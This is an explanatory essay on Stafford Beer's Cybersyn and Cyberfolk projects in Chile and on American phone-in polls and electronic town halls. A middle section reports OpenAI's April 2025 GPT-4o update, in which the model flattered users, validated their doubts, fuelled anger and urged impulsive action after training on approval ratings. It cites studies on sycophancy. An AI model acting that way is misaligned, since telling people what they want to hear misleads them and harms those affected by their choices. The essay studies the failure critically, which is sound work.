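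The engineers set the waiting time for each firm, which Beer called "designing freedom". If the wait is too long, a shortage at one mill can stop the clothing factories it supplies, but if it is too short, headquarters ends up handling problems as small as a broken loom. Beer's plan also let a factory add its own indices without telling anyone what they measured, and the computer would monitor them and report only to that factory's managers.

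### What was running by 1973?

The first test version of Cyberstride produced results in March 1972, but scaling it up was much slower. The team had to adjust the software separately for each index, or series of figures, and in May, when computer time was scarce, adjusting it for eight indices took a week. Beer's plan called for tens of thousands. At eight a week, even 10,000 would have taken 24 years, so the team had to write more programs to handle the adjustment. By July the computer was routinely processing thirty indices. The permanent version of Cyberstride, due at the end of August, produced its first printout on 11 November.

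These dates matter because Beer and Medina give very different figures for how much of the economy the system covered. Beer wrote that by around October 1972 some 70 per cent of the industrial economy, or about 400 enterprises, was using it. Medina, drawing on Allende's message to Congress, says that in May 1973 it included 26.7 per cent of nationalised firms "to some degree". These firms, just over 100 in all, brought in half of the nationalised sector's revenue, so on average they earned nearly three times as much as the firms left out.

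The two counts probably describe different things. If just over 100 firms made up 26.7 per cent of the sector, the whole sector had roughly 400, so Beer seems to have counted every firm that could send a telex. He is very unlikely to have meant firms whose production the software was monitoring, because three months earlier the software had been handling thirty indices, enough for three to six factories. Medina's figure is the safer guide to how far the whole system had spread, but it is little help in judging how well the system worked in each firm.

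Data also arrived late. Factory managers forgot to send their figures, and Isaquino Benadof, who ran the computing side in Santiago, remembered having to chase them every day as a great frustration. The project had one mainframe at a time. The first, an IBM machine, could take more than 48 hours to return results, so the team moved to a less busy Burroughs computer. They may never have connected the telex machines directly to it. After October 1972, CORFO produced a daily report for the presidential palace with charts of production, transport and trouble spots, but the data were several days old.

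Figures from the previous week were a huge improvement for a president who had been getting statistics six months late, but a warning that takes four days to arrive is worthless to a mill with three days' cotton left. The 2022 *Project Cybersyn* notes call Cyberstride a complete flop as an early-warning system for this reason, and add that late warnings gave busy managers little reason to send their own data on time. That judgement is fair for the system as it ran, though faster computing and a few more clerks might have made the warnings early enough to be useful, which would have given managers a reason to report promptly.

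The third part, an economic simulator called CHECO, never got past the experimental stage. Beer distrusted the standard planning method, a large table showing what each industry buys from the others, because it assumed a fixed economic structure while Allende was trying to change that structure. He wanted a model in which planners could alter the connections and see the effects. Ron Anderton, a British systems engineer, built one with a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while Chilean colleagues checked his calculations. By September 1972 they had an experimental model covering national income, inflation and foreign exchange.

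The Chilean team considered itself still to be learning how to build simulations, and nobody was keen to rely on the results. The simulations used the same late national statistics that Cybersyn was meant to replace. Beer intended to feed in each day's factory figures and rerun a ten-year forecast every night, a plan he later called "a dream unfulfilled". He took some hints from the simulations himself, but Medina's book apparently gives no case of a decision-maker consulting them.

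The operations room is the best-known part of Project Cybersyn because its photographs look like a film set. It was a hexagon ten metres across, with seven chairs facing inwards and screens on the walls. Large buttons in the armrests called up any of 1,200 pictures. Each list on the main screen had up to thirty titles, and a user chose one by pressing some combination of five buttons, which allowed 32 possibilities. Slide projectors sat behind the screens, and graphic designers had drawn every chart by hand. Staff also changed the warning displays by hand because there was no money to connect them to the computer.

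Beer reported the room finished and "in experimental working order" on 10 January 1973, three months late. Medina dates its completion to late December, with very limited functions, and says it never became operational. The two accounts are compatible because a room can work in a demonstration without anyone using it to run an industry. However, the slides it displayed could be a week old, although the system was designed to eliminate delay.

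### The truck owners' strike

The only major test of Cybersyn's network was unplanned. In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike against the government, and shopkeepers, professional associations and bank clerks joined in. Food, fuel and raw materials stopped moving. Flores set up an emergency centre where Cybersyn staff and senior officials followed events by telex. Beer called the noise of twenty machines in one room "indescribable" and estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day.

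From the messages, the government learned which roads were open, where its trucks were, and which places were running out of which supplies. Gustavo Silva, a CORFO energy official, credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government, to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers. So few trucks could not have replaced normal freight, but good information matters most when vehicles are scarce. If only one tanker is available, for example, it helps a great deal to know which hospital is about to run out of fuel.

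The government survived the strike, and Allende soon made Flores minister of the economy. The strike ended in a political deal that brought three senior military officers into the cabinet. The telex network probably gave the government more time and a stronger bargaining position, but the evidence does not support the claim, made in some later accounts, that Cybersyn broke the strike.

It is also doubtful how much of this was cybernetics. The emergency centre seems to have made no use of Cyberstride, the simulator or the unfinished control room. People typed messages, and other people read them and made decisions. According to the 2022 notes, telegrams would have done as well, although they would have needed an organisation to send and sort them, which the Cybersyn team already had. The project deserves credit for the network and the people who ran it, but the strike provides almost no evidence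 about whether Cybersyn's indices and alarms worked.

### Did workers have any control over it?

Allende told Beer that the system had to be decentralising, open to worker participation and anti-bureaucratic. Beer agreed enthusiastically. He wanted workers' committees to run the operations rooms, and planned simple versions with blackboards for every factory. He argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than the people who spent their lives working in it. At Beer's request, the folk singer Ángel Parra wrote a song about the project for use on the factory floor.

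The engineers had instructions to build their factory models with the workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to workers or ignored them and dealt with management instead. Some played down the project's politics to avoid labour disputes. The team drew up training courses, but the project ended before the courses had any effect, and most workers never knew that the system existed.

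Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the central idea. Managers accepted the work as long as it gave them better tools for traditional management, and Kohn feared it would add to the bureaucracy. This is strong evidence because Kohn worked on the project and wrote before the coup, when he had no reason to make excuses for a failed project.

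There was at least one exception, the electrical appliance maker MADEMSA. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, said that employees took an interest in the indices and used them as a basis for bonuses that rewarded collective output. Beca also directed ECOM, the national computing centre, so he had reason to speak well of the project, and the factory dropped Cybersyn when he left. If participation depended on a manager so closely tied to the project, it would not have spread very far.

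The design gave workers little say. The closest thing to a measure of their feelings was an index of "social unease", which compared the number of people on the payroll with the number who turned up. Absence can be a sign of low morale, but it can also result from flu or a bus strike, and it doesn't show what workers want to change. The index would also have missed workers who were furious about safety but came in because they needed the wages.

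Medina finds the same limits in the control room. Beer chose big buttons over a keyboard partly so that the men in the chairs would not need a typist, whom he called "the girl between themselves and the machinery". The designers thought of a worker as a man in a factory, which excluded the women who did the clerical work.

Cybersyn kept its promise of autonomy no better than its promise of participation. Factories' main protection against interference from Santiago was the waiting period before an alarm went to higher management. Benadof recalled that his office sent its results to CORFO's telex room each afternoon without first notifying the interventors. In her book, Medina describes staff alerting the firm, the telex room and Raúl Espejo, the Chilean project director, at the same time. The two accounts differ on whether the factory got a warning, but in both, staff informed headquarters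 without waiting. The safeguard failed without any minister abolishing it, because it depended on staff holding back information they already had, and they found it easier to pass it on.

The press had meanwhile portrayed the system as a tool of control. In January 1973 the centrist magazine *Ercilla* wrote about Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* claimed that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. In Britain *New Scientist* and the radical magazine *Science for People* criticised the system for excessive central control. The American computing expert Herb Grosch instead insisted that nobody could have built such a system in a few months with Chile's equipment, and added that this was lucky for humanity.

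In 1973, Grosch was nearer the truth than the critics who saw Cybersyn as a machine for controlling the population. The government received only a handful of numbers a day from about a hundred firms, often late, so it could not have controlled anyone by computer. Beer also had a reasonable answer to the criticism that the system was centralised. He would have preferred a small computer in every factory, but used a central machine because Chile could not buy anything else.

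Beer was less able to answer the question of how others might use the tools. During 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. Members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, except for the worker participation. In April he warned his colleagues that if people took the invention apart and used only the pieces they liked, those pieces "could become instruments of oppression".

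Rod Thomas, of Newcastle Business School, has since applied a test from political philosophy to the leaders of the Chilean government and concluded that they were not hostile to political freedom or democracy. This is a good defence of their intentions, but it does not address Beer's worry about their successors.

### What the coup cut short

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces attacked the presidential palace, and Allende was dead by the afternoon. Members of the project left CORFO carrying documents. The military tried several times to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the operations room.

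The coup is enough to explain why Cybersyn ended, because the government funding it was still trying to expand it. CORFO had set up a new department to bring more firms into the system. Allende had shown no sign of losing interest, and three days before the coup he asked the team to move the operations room into the palace, possibly to be closer to the telex network. Nobody knows whether the project would have lasted another five years.

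But Cybersyn's leaders had already begun to disagree about what it could do. As a minister, Flores came to think it was useful but far too small to deal with runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices and the threat of violence. Beer concluded from the strike that cybernetics should extend to distribution, consumption and eventually the whole process of government. Several of his Chilean colleagues found this politically unrealistic, and by February 1973 he was writing that his relationship with Flores had almost completely collapsed.

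Flores's argument was stronger, at least for Chile in 1973. Cybersyn measured production inside state firms, while much of the crisis was happening outside them. If our cotton mill made and reported its usual 60 rolls a day, but a dealer hid all the cloth and sold it on the black market at five times the price, the mill's indices would not change even though the shops had no shirts. Beer later accepted that the model could not properly represent the changes under Allende, because they were changes in how people managed the economy and had little to do with who legally owned it.

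Even if Cyberstride's warnings had been perfect, people would still have had to do the hardest work, which was fixing the problems. If the mill was short of cotton, someone had to find another supplier and the foreign currency to pay for it, while the United States was blocking credit and Chile's reserves were running out. Cyberstride could not decide whether the last dollars should go to the mill or to a drug factory. It is therefore misleading to call Cybersyn a planned economy run by computer, as some admirers do. The 2022 notes suggest that if everything had gone well, Chile would have ended up with an early version of what managers now call a dashboard, which seems about right.

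Cybersyn does not prove the case of opponents of economic planning, that computers cannot run an economy, either. It never tried to set prices or allocate goods, and it had one computer and less than two years, in a country under economic siege. It is unknown whether its warnings raised output in the firms that received them. Nobody seems to have compared the hundred or so firms in the system with the three hundred outside it, and a simple comparison would have been misleading anyway because the firms in the system were so much larger and richer.

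## Can a live meter of public approval steer a government or an AI model?

In March 1972 Stafford Beer proposed a way for Chileans to show their government how they felt during a political broadcast. Viewers would turn a dial to any point between total disquiet and total satisfaction, and a large meter in the studio would display the combined reading to the officials and to everyone at home. Beer called the scheme Project Cyberfolk, according to Medina. His team had ten prototype dials and ran one small trial, but the system never went into public use in Chile.

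Beer described a plan for official rooms around the country, each with a television set and a "properly constituted sample" of people, with about one dial for every three of them. The wiring would add up the voltages from the dials, and the total would move the needle in the studio. In theory this was better than QUBE, because the organisers would choose a sample instead of counting whoever happened to be watching. Popular accounts usually describe a more ambitious plan, with a dial in every living room. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, which quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov, describes the dials as reporting the happiness of the whole nation over the television networks.

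### Why Beer preferred a dial to a vote

Beer's argument began with Ashby's law, which he had also used to design Cybersyn. Citizens have far more wishes and complaints than any government can hear, so democracies reduce them to a manageable number. Parties bundle opinions, representatives speak for whole districts, and elections come only every few years. Beer thought this had worked, if sluggishly, until television let governments address every home daily while citizens could still answer only at elections. He predicted that pressure would build until citizens demonstrated or even revolted. Chile's governing parties were then debating whether to replace the two chambers of Congress with a "People's Assembly", and Beer suggested his dials as a way such an assembly might work.

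Beer objected that in plebiscites, opinion polls and computer systems that processed the public's answers live on television, whoever wrote the questions had already shaped the issue. People could appear to support a policy they disliked because they had answered a question they wished nobody had asked, and they could not raise anything the organisers had left out. Some would struggle with the format, and others would lie for fear of being identified and punished. Beer wrote this more than five years before QUBE opened, and most of it applies to QUBE.

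He argued that a dial avoided these problems. People used it without being asked a question, so no leading question could bias the result. They did not have to explain or justify a reading, since their brains had already weighed everything they knew. The wire carried only a sum of voltages, so the government could not tell how any one person felt. The reading was also immediate, unlike elections and most polls.

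Beer cared just as much that everyone could see the meter. In *The Science of the Unknowable*, Pickering (2006), a historian of cybernetics, explains that viewers would see their collective response to a speech and know that the politician could see it too. They could then expect him to act on it, and respond again to whatever he did. A minister can ignore a private poll without anyone finding out, but he could not pretend he hadn't seen a large meter right beside him. Pickering considers Beer one of the few thinkers with new ideas about making democracy work in practice.

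The claim of immediacy is sound, but the other two need qualifying. The readings would have been anonymous to the government but not to the neighbours, because three people sharing a dial would have to agree on where to set it. And although people using the dial were not answering a set question, the broadcast would shape their responses in much the same way. Whoever chose the topic and the speaker would decide what people were reacting to, so the programme's producer would control the agenda instead of a questionnaire writer. Beer understood that the broadcaster mattered. He noted that the political opposition controlled Santiago's effective public channel, and he thought that a channel for experiments in social democracy was overdue.

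### What happened when fifteen people tried it

Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, built the prototypes in England. A single loop of wire connected the ten dials to one large meter. Anyone could turn a dial at any moment, so he had to damp the needle heavily to stop it jumping about.

About fifteen people, all friends within the project, used the dials to respond to a lecture. They found the system exciting and quickly learned to rig it. Groups of listeners conspired to unsettle the lecturer by switching their dials between approval and disapproval. He said afterwards that speakers usually stay calm because they don't know how the audience is reacting.

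The plotting did not trouble Beer much. He pointed out that coalitions are normal in democratic assemblies and that banning them might make the results sterile. That is a fair defence of voting blocs, but these listeners only wanted to see the lecturer lose his composure, and while they were trying to make that happen, the needle no longer measured how they felt. A trial among friends is weak evidence of how strangers would behave with a real decision at stake. If anything, strangers with something to gain would have had more reason to cheat.

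The team also prepared an experiment in a factory, but the coup prevented it. Each group of workers would have had a dial on the wall, and meters at the entrance and in the boss's office would have shown the total for the plant. Beer imagined a group turning its dial down because raw materials had failed to arrive, then seeing on the way out that the factory was content overall. The workers might decide that they had overreacted or that management had fooled everyone else, and either conclusion would give them something to discuss.

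This was probably Beer's best idea for using the dial. The boss could walk over to an unhappy section and ask what was wrong, which a minister watching a national total could not do.

### What one number leaves out

Suppose the national dial runs from 0 to 100 and falls from 60 to 45 while a minister explains a new food distribution system. Viewers may dislike the plan, or they may like it but doubt that the lorries will come. Some may be annoyed because they queued for bread that afternoon. The minister has to guess the reason, and if she guesses wrong, she may drop the part of the plan that people wanted.

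A combined reading also hides disagreement. The average is 50 if everyone sets the dial at 50, but also if half the country sets it at 0 and the other half at 100. A government can probably carry on in the first case, but in the second the country may be close to civil conflict. The dial was least informative about this kind of division, which Chile had in 1972.

The reading also can't separate a policy from the person presenting it. QUBE's poll after President Carter's speech included a separate question about his leadership, but a viewer with only a dial who likes the policy and dislikes the minister has to average the two opinions. To tell them apart, a broadcaster would need to have several people present the same policy to similar audiences and compare the results.

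The problem is more serious when officials care about the reading. Suppose the minister has ten units of money to divide between cheap bread and new water pipes. Each unit spent on bread raises the dial by 3 points tonight, but the effect is gone by next year. Each unit spent on pipes raises it by 1 point tonight, because people like the announcement, and by 5 points next year, when the water arrives. The dial starts at 50.

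| How she spends the money | Dial tonight | Dial next year, before any new spending |
|---|---|---|
| All on pipes | 60 | 100 |
| Half on each | 70 | 75 |
| All on bread | 80 | 50 |

Tonight's ranking of the options is the exact reverse of next year's. If the minister follows the live meter, she will choose the option that leaves people least satisfied in the long run, even though every dial is accurate and everyone is honest.

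Now suppose she had been splitting the money evenly, and the president announces he will promote ministers according to their readings. She moves all the money to bread. Her score rises from 70 to 80, so the ministry looks better run, but nobody gets any pipes. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded or punished according to it. The public can distort the reading too. Because the wiring adds up voltages, a mildly annoyed viewer has more influence by turning the dial all the way to zero.

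Beer thought the overriding consideration for any large system of this kind was the public's delay in recognising what a policy would do. He recalled a complaint by the British politician Richard Crossman, who had just left office, that he had taken the blame for his predecessor's foolish decisions and his successor would now get the credit for his wise ones. Approval that arrives this late can push a government in the wrong direction, much as a slow thermostat keeps heating a room that is already warm. Beer believed that cybernetics could in principle correct for such delays, but that this would be very hard with a free press commenting on everything, and he did not want to give up the free press.

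However, although the dial would have told the minister sooner how people felt that night, it would not have shortened the more important delay, the time it took to lay the pipes. Beer also imagined the needle falling as officials in the operations room pursued an unpopular line of enquiry, and he counted this as participation. In 1972 these would have included how much food the country could afford to import.

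### The chatbot that agreed too much

In April 2025 OpenAI had a problem much like the minister's. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had seen by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

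OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each one.

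The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone choosing flattery. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins 0.72 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.64. The flattering answer starts to win at about 29 per cent, so a developer could raise the weight from 10 to 25 per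 cent, see the frank answer still winning, and conclude that the ratings were harmless.

OpenAI described this as an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. That is plausible, but how much the ratings contributed remains unclear. The obvious test would be to train a version of the update without the new signal, and neither account reports such a test.

### Why the tests missed it

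Before releasing the model, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations, and the results looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

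The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model and said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied largely on the kind of approval that the update had just trained the model to win. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The expert testers provided a more independent check.

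OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites later documentation of a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, so developers can also correct the problem during training.

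A less reassuring promise in OpenAI's first account was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but not if they stay satisfied with an adviser who is bad for them. Some experimental evidence suggests they might.

### Do people reward flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI replies about conflicts with other people. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on each rating, after adjusting for factors such as participants' gender and attitudes to AI.

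| What participants rated | Effect of a sycophantic reply | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.29 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.51 | 0.13 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.53 | 0.14 |

A developer who saw only the first three rows would think the sycophantic model was better. The last two rows suggest that it left people surer of themselves and less willing to make up. The ratings are about intentions, so they do not show how many friendships suffered. But the harm falls partly on the other person in the quarrel, who never gave a rating, so counting the ratings more carefully would not add that person's view to the data.

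The effect on people's sense of being in the right was larger among those with more favourable attitudes to AI. This was the only such difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons in the analysis. If other studies find the same, the most enthusiastic users would be among the easiest to flatter, and they may also rate the most answers.

Training a model to sound friendly can also make it sycophantic, even if the developer removes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models that researchers had trained to sound warmer without using a feed of public approval. The training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when users included a false belief of their own in the question.

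Researchers also disagree about when sycophancy enters a model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found it in models before any training on human feedback, but a later check on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the result. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures, across the stages of training, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, how often it repeats a user's opinions, and how far it goes to protect a user's self-image. As its title suggests, the paper disputes the usual explanation, which blames people's preferences.

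That caution is reasonable, but approval data probably strengthen sycophancy, even though it can also have other causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises earlier research on 11 models, which protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did. In 48 per cent of cases, the models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was asking. The same research found that the datasets of preferred answers that developers use for training rewarded this behaviour.

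In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, researchers responded to a model's answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?", which express doubt without giving a reason. All ten models they tested performed worse afterwards. Unexplained disapproval can make the recipient change something that was right, and a nervous minister watching Beer's dial might react the same way.

### A rating is not a vote on policy

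Someone who clicks the thumbs-up under an answer is judging one reply to their own request. They are the best judge of whether it was useful to them, and usually nobody else has to live with it. Beer's dial was about decisions that would bind everyone, including people who had set their own dials at zero. A citizen who turned the dial also knew that it was a message to the government, whereas a user who enjoys a compliment has not asked the model to compliment everyone.

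The difference shrinks once a developer trains on the ratings, because training pools many private judgements into one default for everybody. In April 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. OpenAI acknowledged that one default could not suit them all and said it would offer a choice of personalities. That remedy suits a chatbot much better than a country, because users can each choose a blunt or a gentle assistant, but neighbours have to share a water system.

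Mistakes are also easier to reverse in an AI model than in a government. OpenAI restored the old version in about a day, and it could give the old and new models the same questions and compare the answers. A minister who has spent money meant for pipes on bread cannot get it back or find out what the dial would have shown if she had chosen differently. Because a developer can catch a bad signal more easily than any government could, its failure to check for one is harder to excuse.

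Beer's design was more democratic in one respect, though, because everyone could see his meter and would know that the officials could see it too. ChatGPT's users cannot see the total of their ratings or how much weight it carries in training. They learned about the new reward signal only because the company explained the update after it went wrong.

### Using approval as an alarm

Developers and governments still have reason to pay attention to approval. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is useful if someone then reads the conversation to find out what. Users' ratings had probably helped to cause the problem with GPT-4o, but user feedback also helped to expose it, as one of the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it discovered the problem.

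Beer's own theory supports this use better than it supports steering by the dial's reading. In Cybersyn, the first warning of a changed index was meant for the factory's own manager. It came with no instructions, and he was not rewarded for making it go away. He was supposed to investigate, using flow charts and measurements that were separate from the alarm. The national dial had no equivalent of the flow chart. A government could have supplied one by sending people out with open questions after a sudden fall, while judging the water policy by whether the water arrived.

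The equivalent for an AI model would be to use bad ratings to choose which conversations to examine, and to use accuracy tests, expert judgement and the written specification to decide what a better answer would have been. This gives up some information, since ratings also show which of two good answers people find clearer, so a developer may reasonably keep a small weight on them. It would weaken the incentive to flatter, although a company that judges its staff by the number of complaints could bring it back.

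An alarm of this kind works for faults that annoy people, such as a wrong date or a refusal to answer a harmless question, but it still misses errors that please them. If a chatbot wrongly persuades someone that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, that user has no reason to press the thumbs-down. To find such errors, developers have to search conversations that users liked.

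## Whose views did phone-in polls and electronic town halls record?

Phone-in polls recorded the views of people who were watching a programme, cared enough about the question to dial, and got through. Stafford Beer had wanted to give his approval dials to a chosen sample, but American broadcasters of the 1980s and early 1990s mostly invited anyone with a telephone to take part. Viewers rang in with answers to a presenter's question, and a computer counted them. In 1992 a presidential candidate proposed to govern with the help of such counts.

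### Ross Perot's electronic town hall

Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, ran for president as an independent in 1992 and won 19 per cent of the vote. That year, the political scientist James Fishkin described Perot's plan for electronic town halls in The American Prospect. Perot would explain a major issue such as the budget deficit on television, "in depth, not in soundbites", and viewers would then call a free number. Computers would tally the calls by congressional district, and the results would get Congress and the White House "dancing together like Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers". The Texas Observer (1992) traced the idea to a television series Perot had planned in 1970, in which selected experts were to discuss the issues of the day.

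Perot saw citizens as the owners of the country, who should give Congress its instructions. In *Perot and Con* (1993), the journalist Christopher Georges summarised the argument of Perot and other supporters of teledemocracy that special interests controlled Congress and that it moved far too slowly. They thought a direct vote would avoid both problems, because lobbyists could not buy the whole public and the public would not need months of haggling. Perot also had a point about soundbites. Fishkin reports that the average time a presidential candidate spoke without interruption on the evening news fell from about 42 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988.

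It was never quite clear how much power the calls would have. Perot often described them as advice to the president and Congress, but according to an account published by Elon University, he wanted a national referendum to replace Congress's vote on new federal taxes. He also offered to resign if enough citizens phoned or faxed the White House to demand it.

A companion article in The American Prospect asked who "we" were in Perot's proposed address to viewers, "Here are the alternatives that we face." Perot had little regard for parties, so the president would apparently choose the options, explain them and announce the result. This is agenda control on a larger scale than QUBE's, and even a perfect count of the calls would not have reduced it.

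Perot tried out the electronic town hall after the election, with a television presentation and a questionnaire in the magazine *TV Guide*. In *The comprehensive electronic town meeting and its role in 21st century democracy* (2001), Becker, one of the designers of the Hawaii experiments, called it the "worst-case scenario" for teledemocrats like himself, because the presentation was biased and anyone could send in an answer.

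### Two polls on one evening

The television networks had already tried the counting part of Perot's plan. After the debate between President Carter and Ronald Reagan in October 1980, ABC asked viewers to call a 900 number, at their own expense, and say who had won. Callers chose Reagan by two to one, while polls of random samples showed a close contest. ABC announced its result but admitted that the survey was unscientific.

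CBS ran a much better test on 28 January 1992. Straight after President Bush's State of the Union address, it broadcast *America on the Line*, an hour-long special that invited viewers to phone in answers to questions about the economy. It had also recruited a random sample of 1,241 adults to watch the same programme and answer the same questions by telephone. The pollster Nick Panagakis compared the two groups' answers in *How accurate are call-in polls?* (1992).

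| Answer | Random sample | Callers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances worse than four years ago | 32% | 54% | +22 |
| Finances the same | 44% | 17% | −27 |
| Finances better | 24% | 29% | +5 |
| Worried that they or a relative would lose a job | 48% | 64% | +16 |
| Media exaggerate economic conditions | 35% | 39% | +4 |

Fishkin gives slightly different figures, with 53 per cent of callers saying they were worse off, and says the question was about the previous year. These differences don't affect the conclusion.

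Panagakis attributed the pattern to the subject of the programme. In his account, people who were worse off called because they had a complaint to make about the economy. Callers did not expect the question about the media, and the two groups nearly agreed on it. He predicted that if CBS had advertised a programme about media coverage, the large gap would have appeared on that question instead.

People whose finances had improved were also more likely to call than those whose finances had not changed. The largest group in the random sample, the 44 per cent whose situation was the same, was almost absent from the phone-in poll. By these figures, someone who was worse off was more than four times as likely to be counted as someone whose finances had not changed. A politician who relied on the calls would have thought the country angrier and more divided than it was.

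### Why more callers did not help

CBS counted about 317,500 of the roughly 24.6 million calls that viewers attempted. Panagakis reports that a CBS executive was "very pleased" with the response. However, a poll of only 1,241 people was better than the call-in poll.

One way to see how little the calls were worth is to ask how small a random sample would do equally badly. If 32 per cent of a population are worse off, the typical error of a random sample of *n* people is the square root of 0.32 × 0.68 ÷ *n*. Taking 32 per cent as the truth and Fishkin's 53 per cent as the callers' answer, the error was 21 points, or 0.21. Then:

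*n* = (0.32 × 0.68) ÷ 0.21² ≈ 4.9

On this question, CBS would typically have done as well by asking five people chosen at random.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that explains how so many answers can carry so little information:

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*

In this formula, *f* is the share of the population that the poll counts. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how much people's answers vary, and here it is the square root of 0.32 × 0.68, or about 0.47. The most important term, *r*, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the poll counts that person. If worse-off people are more likely to call, *r* is above zero. Random selection keeps *r* very close to zero because a person's chance of being selected doesn't depend on their answer.

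The United States had roughly 190 million adults in 1992, so CBS counted about one in 600, which makes the middle term about 24. Because the formula multiplies *r* by that term, a correlation of only about 0.018 is enough to produce an error of 0.21. CBS could detect the error only by comparing the callers' answers with those of a random sample it had also paid for.

If CBS had installed enough lines to take all 24.6 million calls, and each had come from a different adult, the poll would have counted 13 per cent of the population and the middle term would have fallen from 24 to 2.6. But if the extra callers had been the same sort of people as before, worse-off adults would still have been about 2.4 times as likely as everyone else to be counted. In that case *r* would have risen to about 0.17, and the error would still have been 21 points.

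More answers would have helped only if they came from people who had not bothered to call. Reaching those people is slow and expensive, and it is most of what a good polling company does. The random sample was imperfect because its members had agreed to watch an hour of television about the economy, and CBS had to weight their answers to correct for people who did not respond. But chance alone would typically make a sample of that size wrong by only 1.3 percentage points.

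Perot's plan to count by district would not have solved the problem. CBS's calls would have averaged about 730 per district across the 435 congressional districts. That is a good size for a random sample, so each member of Congress would have received a figure that looked trustworthy but could have been off by 20 points.

### The same questions in New Zealand and Los Angeles

Supporters of teledemocracy had found the same fault ten years earlier. Slaton describes two Televotes in which the organisers surveyed a random sample and also let the general public respond.

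In 1981 New Zealand's newspapers printed the Televote questionnaire on the country's future, and 4,018 readers sent it in. Televote also had a random sample of 964 people. Men made up 69 per cent of the newspaper respondents but half of the random sample. About 42 per cent of the newspaper respondents were college-educated, compared with 15 per cent of the random sample. The organisers printed the questionnaire mainly to get people talking and had never meant the newspaper replies to measure public opinion.

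The random sample also underrepresented some groups. Maori made up 8.6 per cent of the population in the official statistics but 5.1 per cent of the sample, and there were too few people over 65. Only about 54 per cent of those the staff contacted completed the questionnaire, so the sample was still partly self-selected. Even so, the sample was far closer to the population than the newspaper readers were.

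Differences in who answers a poll matter only if those people also hold different opinions. New Zealand had no official result to check this against, but Los Angeles did. In the autumn of 1982, the Los Angeles Televote asked 408 randomly chosen residents about four measures on the California ballot, and a separate poll let anyone answer. Voters then decided the measures. Slaton's table calls the open poll a television poll, though elsewhere she describes it as a newspaper poll. The figures are the percentages in favour.

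| Ballot measure | Actual vote | Random sample | Self-selected poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beverage containers | 43.5% | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Nuclear weapons freeze | 62.0% | 66.3% | 47.4% |
| Water conservation | 46.5% | 49.4% | 59.2% |
| Handgun ban | 48.5% | 48.9% | 34.1% |

The random sample was off by between 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points and predicted the winning side every time. The self-selected poll was off by between 6 and 15 points and predicted the wrong result on the freeze and the water measure, so it was no better than chance at picking winners. A random sample of about 16 people would typically have had errors as large as the self-selected poll's.

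The self-selected poll understated support for the freeze and the handgun ban, which suggests a conservative audience, but it overstated support for the two environmental measures. An organiser who tried to correct the poll by adding a few points to the liberal side of each result would have made two more accurate and two less accurate.

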